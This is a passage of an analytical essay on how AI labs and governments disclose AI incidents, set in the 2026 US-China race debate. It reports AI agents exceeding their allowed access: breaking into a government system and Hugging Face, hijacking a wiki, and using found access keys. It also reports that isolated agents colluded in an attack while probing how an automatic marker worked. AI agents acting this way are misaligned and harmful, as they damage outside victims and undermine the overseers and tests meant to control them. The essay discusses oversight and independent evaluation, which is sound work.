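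Kwon also said that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". That suggests the company had been waiting until it knew more. Any engineer who delays reporting a fault can give the same excuse, though it may well have been true here. Even so, for about four weeks OpenAI knew that its software had broken into a government system, but the government didn't know. Chinese rules require a company to report a serious cybersecurity incident on its own network to the provincial regulator within four hours, though outsiders can't tell how many companies comply.

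*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists several incidents from that summer besides these four. OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, collected American census data with access keys they had found online, and got into a parks app in New South Wales. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Victims probably don't often notice for themselves, since so many had to be told. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents have happened "across the industry".

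### Staff who speak and labs that stop

Staff in American labs can criticise their industry publicly without expecting a treason charge. According to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, some of them published an open letter at the end of July 2026 on pacing, meaning deliberately slowing AI development. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, which singers and politicians passed on. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that he left before he could collect his shares in the company, so speaking freely still cost him financially.

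But these were warnings about AI in general, and Andrew Yao has given similar warnings in Shanghai without losing his standing. Neither the letter nor Coxon's resignation seems to have revealed a fault that an employer was hiding. The evidence from 2026 therefore supports Rice on how freely people can speak, but does little to show whether they would expose a specific secret.

OpenAI also held back a valuable product after bad test results. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests. A lab that cared only about good news would have released the model. No comparable Chinese case is public.

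The timing makes this harder to interpret. OpenAI had just had to explain itself to Hugging Face, Washington and Canberra, and another escape could have harmed it far more than a late release. A company in that position might shelve a risky model out of conscience or fear of exposure. Either would support Rice's argument that exposure works, but the exposure would have come from break-ins that outsiders had already suffered.

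Anthropic's restraint is harder for outsiders to check. On 30 November Amodei wrote in a post that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how closely a model does what its makers intend). Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, quotes the post and treats his whole campaign for regulation as a way to hold back competitors. Only Anthropic has seen the schedule against which the delay is measured, and announcing a delay improves the company's reputation, though the delay may still be real and costly.

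### Letting investigators in

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outsiders investigate. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, published its findings on 26 August, six weeks after the attack. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined in the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic marker worked, whereas The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* describes them as looking for test answers. The difference matters because a model that learns to fool markers could spoil every test, rather than just the one it has answers to.

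Amodei wants such access to be permanent. He proposes "embedded evaluators", outside specialists who would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, check whether it keeps its safety promises and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic committed itself to this in September and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. A good evaluator would read the researcher's original memo, before her lab head shortened it.

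The American Conservative questions how independent the evaluators are. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR's unflattering report on OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, can't settle whether these ties matter, and an equally unflattering report on Anthropic would be better evidence. The magazine also says that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An adviser with $200 million a year to lose has a strong reason not to upset its client, and Neom's managers have shown the risk of letting a client replace an adviser who won't approve the figures.

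The companies also agreed to all this voluntarily and could withdraw. In his November proposals, Amodei asked for a law that would require companies to disclose serious incidents and let the government block the training or release of a dangerous model. A ruler in a personalist regime could order the same thing without a legislature, but his inspectors would work for him, and nobody could publish their findings if he objected.

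### Why a short list proves little

Anyone who compares countries by counting published incidents will reach a misleading answer. The number that the public reads about is

incidents that happen × share noticed × share published

Suppose one country's labs have 100 incidents in a year, notice 30 per cent of them and publish 5 per cent of those. Another country's labs have 10 incidents, notice the same share and publish half of those. In both countries, the public will read about one or two. A short list of disclosures from Chinese, Russian or Emirati labs could therefore mean that the labs have few incidents or that they publish few of them. Historians of nuclear weapons have a similar difficulty, since they know much more about American near misses than Soviet ones, partly because Sagan and others could read American files.

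A short list could have innocent explanations. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, so its labs can run many more agents, which have more chances to misbehave. Chinese models have also done worse in most government tests of breaking into computers, and a model that can't get out of its test environment will cause fewer incidents, however badly it behaves inside.

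Beijing can't stop a company in New York from announcing that it has been attacked, but the company may not know who was responsible. Hugging Face announced a break-in, but it was OpenAI that traced the attack to its own agents. If a Chinese lab's agents broke into a foreign company and the lab kept quiet, the victim would probably blame ordinary hackers.

The government might also know about an incident that the public never hears of. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy, suggests that Beijing would withhold information after a serious AI incident, as it did over Covid. But Sheehan told ChinaTalk that the tests Chinese companies must submit before releasing a model are mostly about political and social content, so a lab could comply fully and still tell the regulator very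 little about what its agents did.

Rice's argument is about what the public hears. It gives good reason to think that Chinese citizens would learn less than American ones, but not that Xi learns less than an American president.

### How a claim reaches Washington

An inflated claim meant for one government can also mislead others, as Perón's fusion announcement did when it made research money easier to get abroad. Foreign visitors can also spread claims. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes a 2026 tour of leading labs by American and British specialists, whose hosts tried hard to make a good impression. The Beijing News then presented the tour as proof to international experts that China could innovate, and quoted an unnamed source who hoped the exposure would help Chinese models find customers abroad.

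In December 2026 Qian reviewed the evidence that Americans commonly cite for China's coming victory. She thinks they mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful abilities, and single examples for the whole picture. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't make up for the advanced chips that Chinese labs lack. Official documents call data a strategic asset, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, so labs in both countries train their models mostly on the same, largely Western, internet. Newspapers report on star researchers who return to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

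Some of the alarm is better founded. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, recorded the week Kimi K3 came out in July, Aqib Zakaria said the model had shattered the illusion that America was pulling away. British and American government tests of its hacking ability only partly support that view. Brookings, a Washington think tank, puts the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind, an estimate vague enough to fit most positions in this debate.

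Amodei wants democracies to slow down, but argues that the size of their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, limits how far they can. If they slow down by more than that lead, he says, projects tied to the Communist Party will pull ahead.

If American labs worked at half speed while Chinese labs continued as before, the gap between them would close by half a month every month. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model about two months behind, which would allow the Americans four months at half speed before the gap closed. The American government's testers put it about eight months behind, which would allow sixteen. If officials in Washington believed DeepSeek's figure and the testers were right, they would needlessly give up a year of slower, more careful work. A lab in Hangzhou that chose flattering benchmarks to impress its customers or its government would have unintentionally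 contributed to that mistake.

Other writers think the limit is looser than Amodei suggests. Parrack argues that the real American advantage is computing power, which a few months of slower research wouldn't remove. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese labs are six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 behind if they couldn't follow American work closely, for instance by training on the output of American models. If American labs held back each new model for longer, Chinese labs would have less to learn from and might slow down too, though this is an estimate and nobody has tried it.

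American companies also gain from a frightening picture of China. Anthropic writes that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, but warns of a future in which an authoritarian state triumphs with the help of American computing power. It urges democracies not to make it easier for the Communist Party to catch up, a policy that would also handicap Anthropic's foreign competitors. Amodei may sincerely believe all this, and his worry about China is hard to reconcile with his wish to slow down. But China Daily called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", nearly the same accusation that Hot Air and The American Conservative made.

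Qian met people in Washington who wanted the United States to be further ahead before it slowed down, but none could tell her how far ahead would be enough. As long as nobody names a figure, every new Chinese claim is a reason to delay slowing down.

American alarm about Chinese progress could also mislead Beijing. If Xi reads that Washington can't risk slowing down because Chinese labs are so close behind, he might take this as independent confirmation of what his labs tell him, since Americans have no reason to flatter them. But if the Americans based their view on Chinese plans and press releases, he would only be reading his own officials' claims again. By contrast, Beria could learn something from the stolen American papers because the Americans had measured their plutonium themselves.
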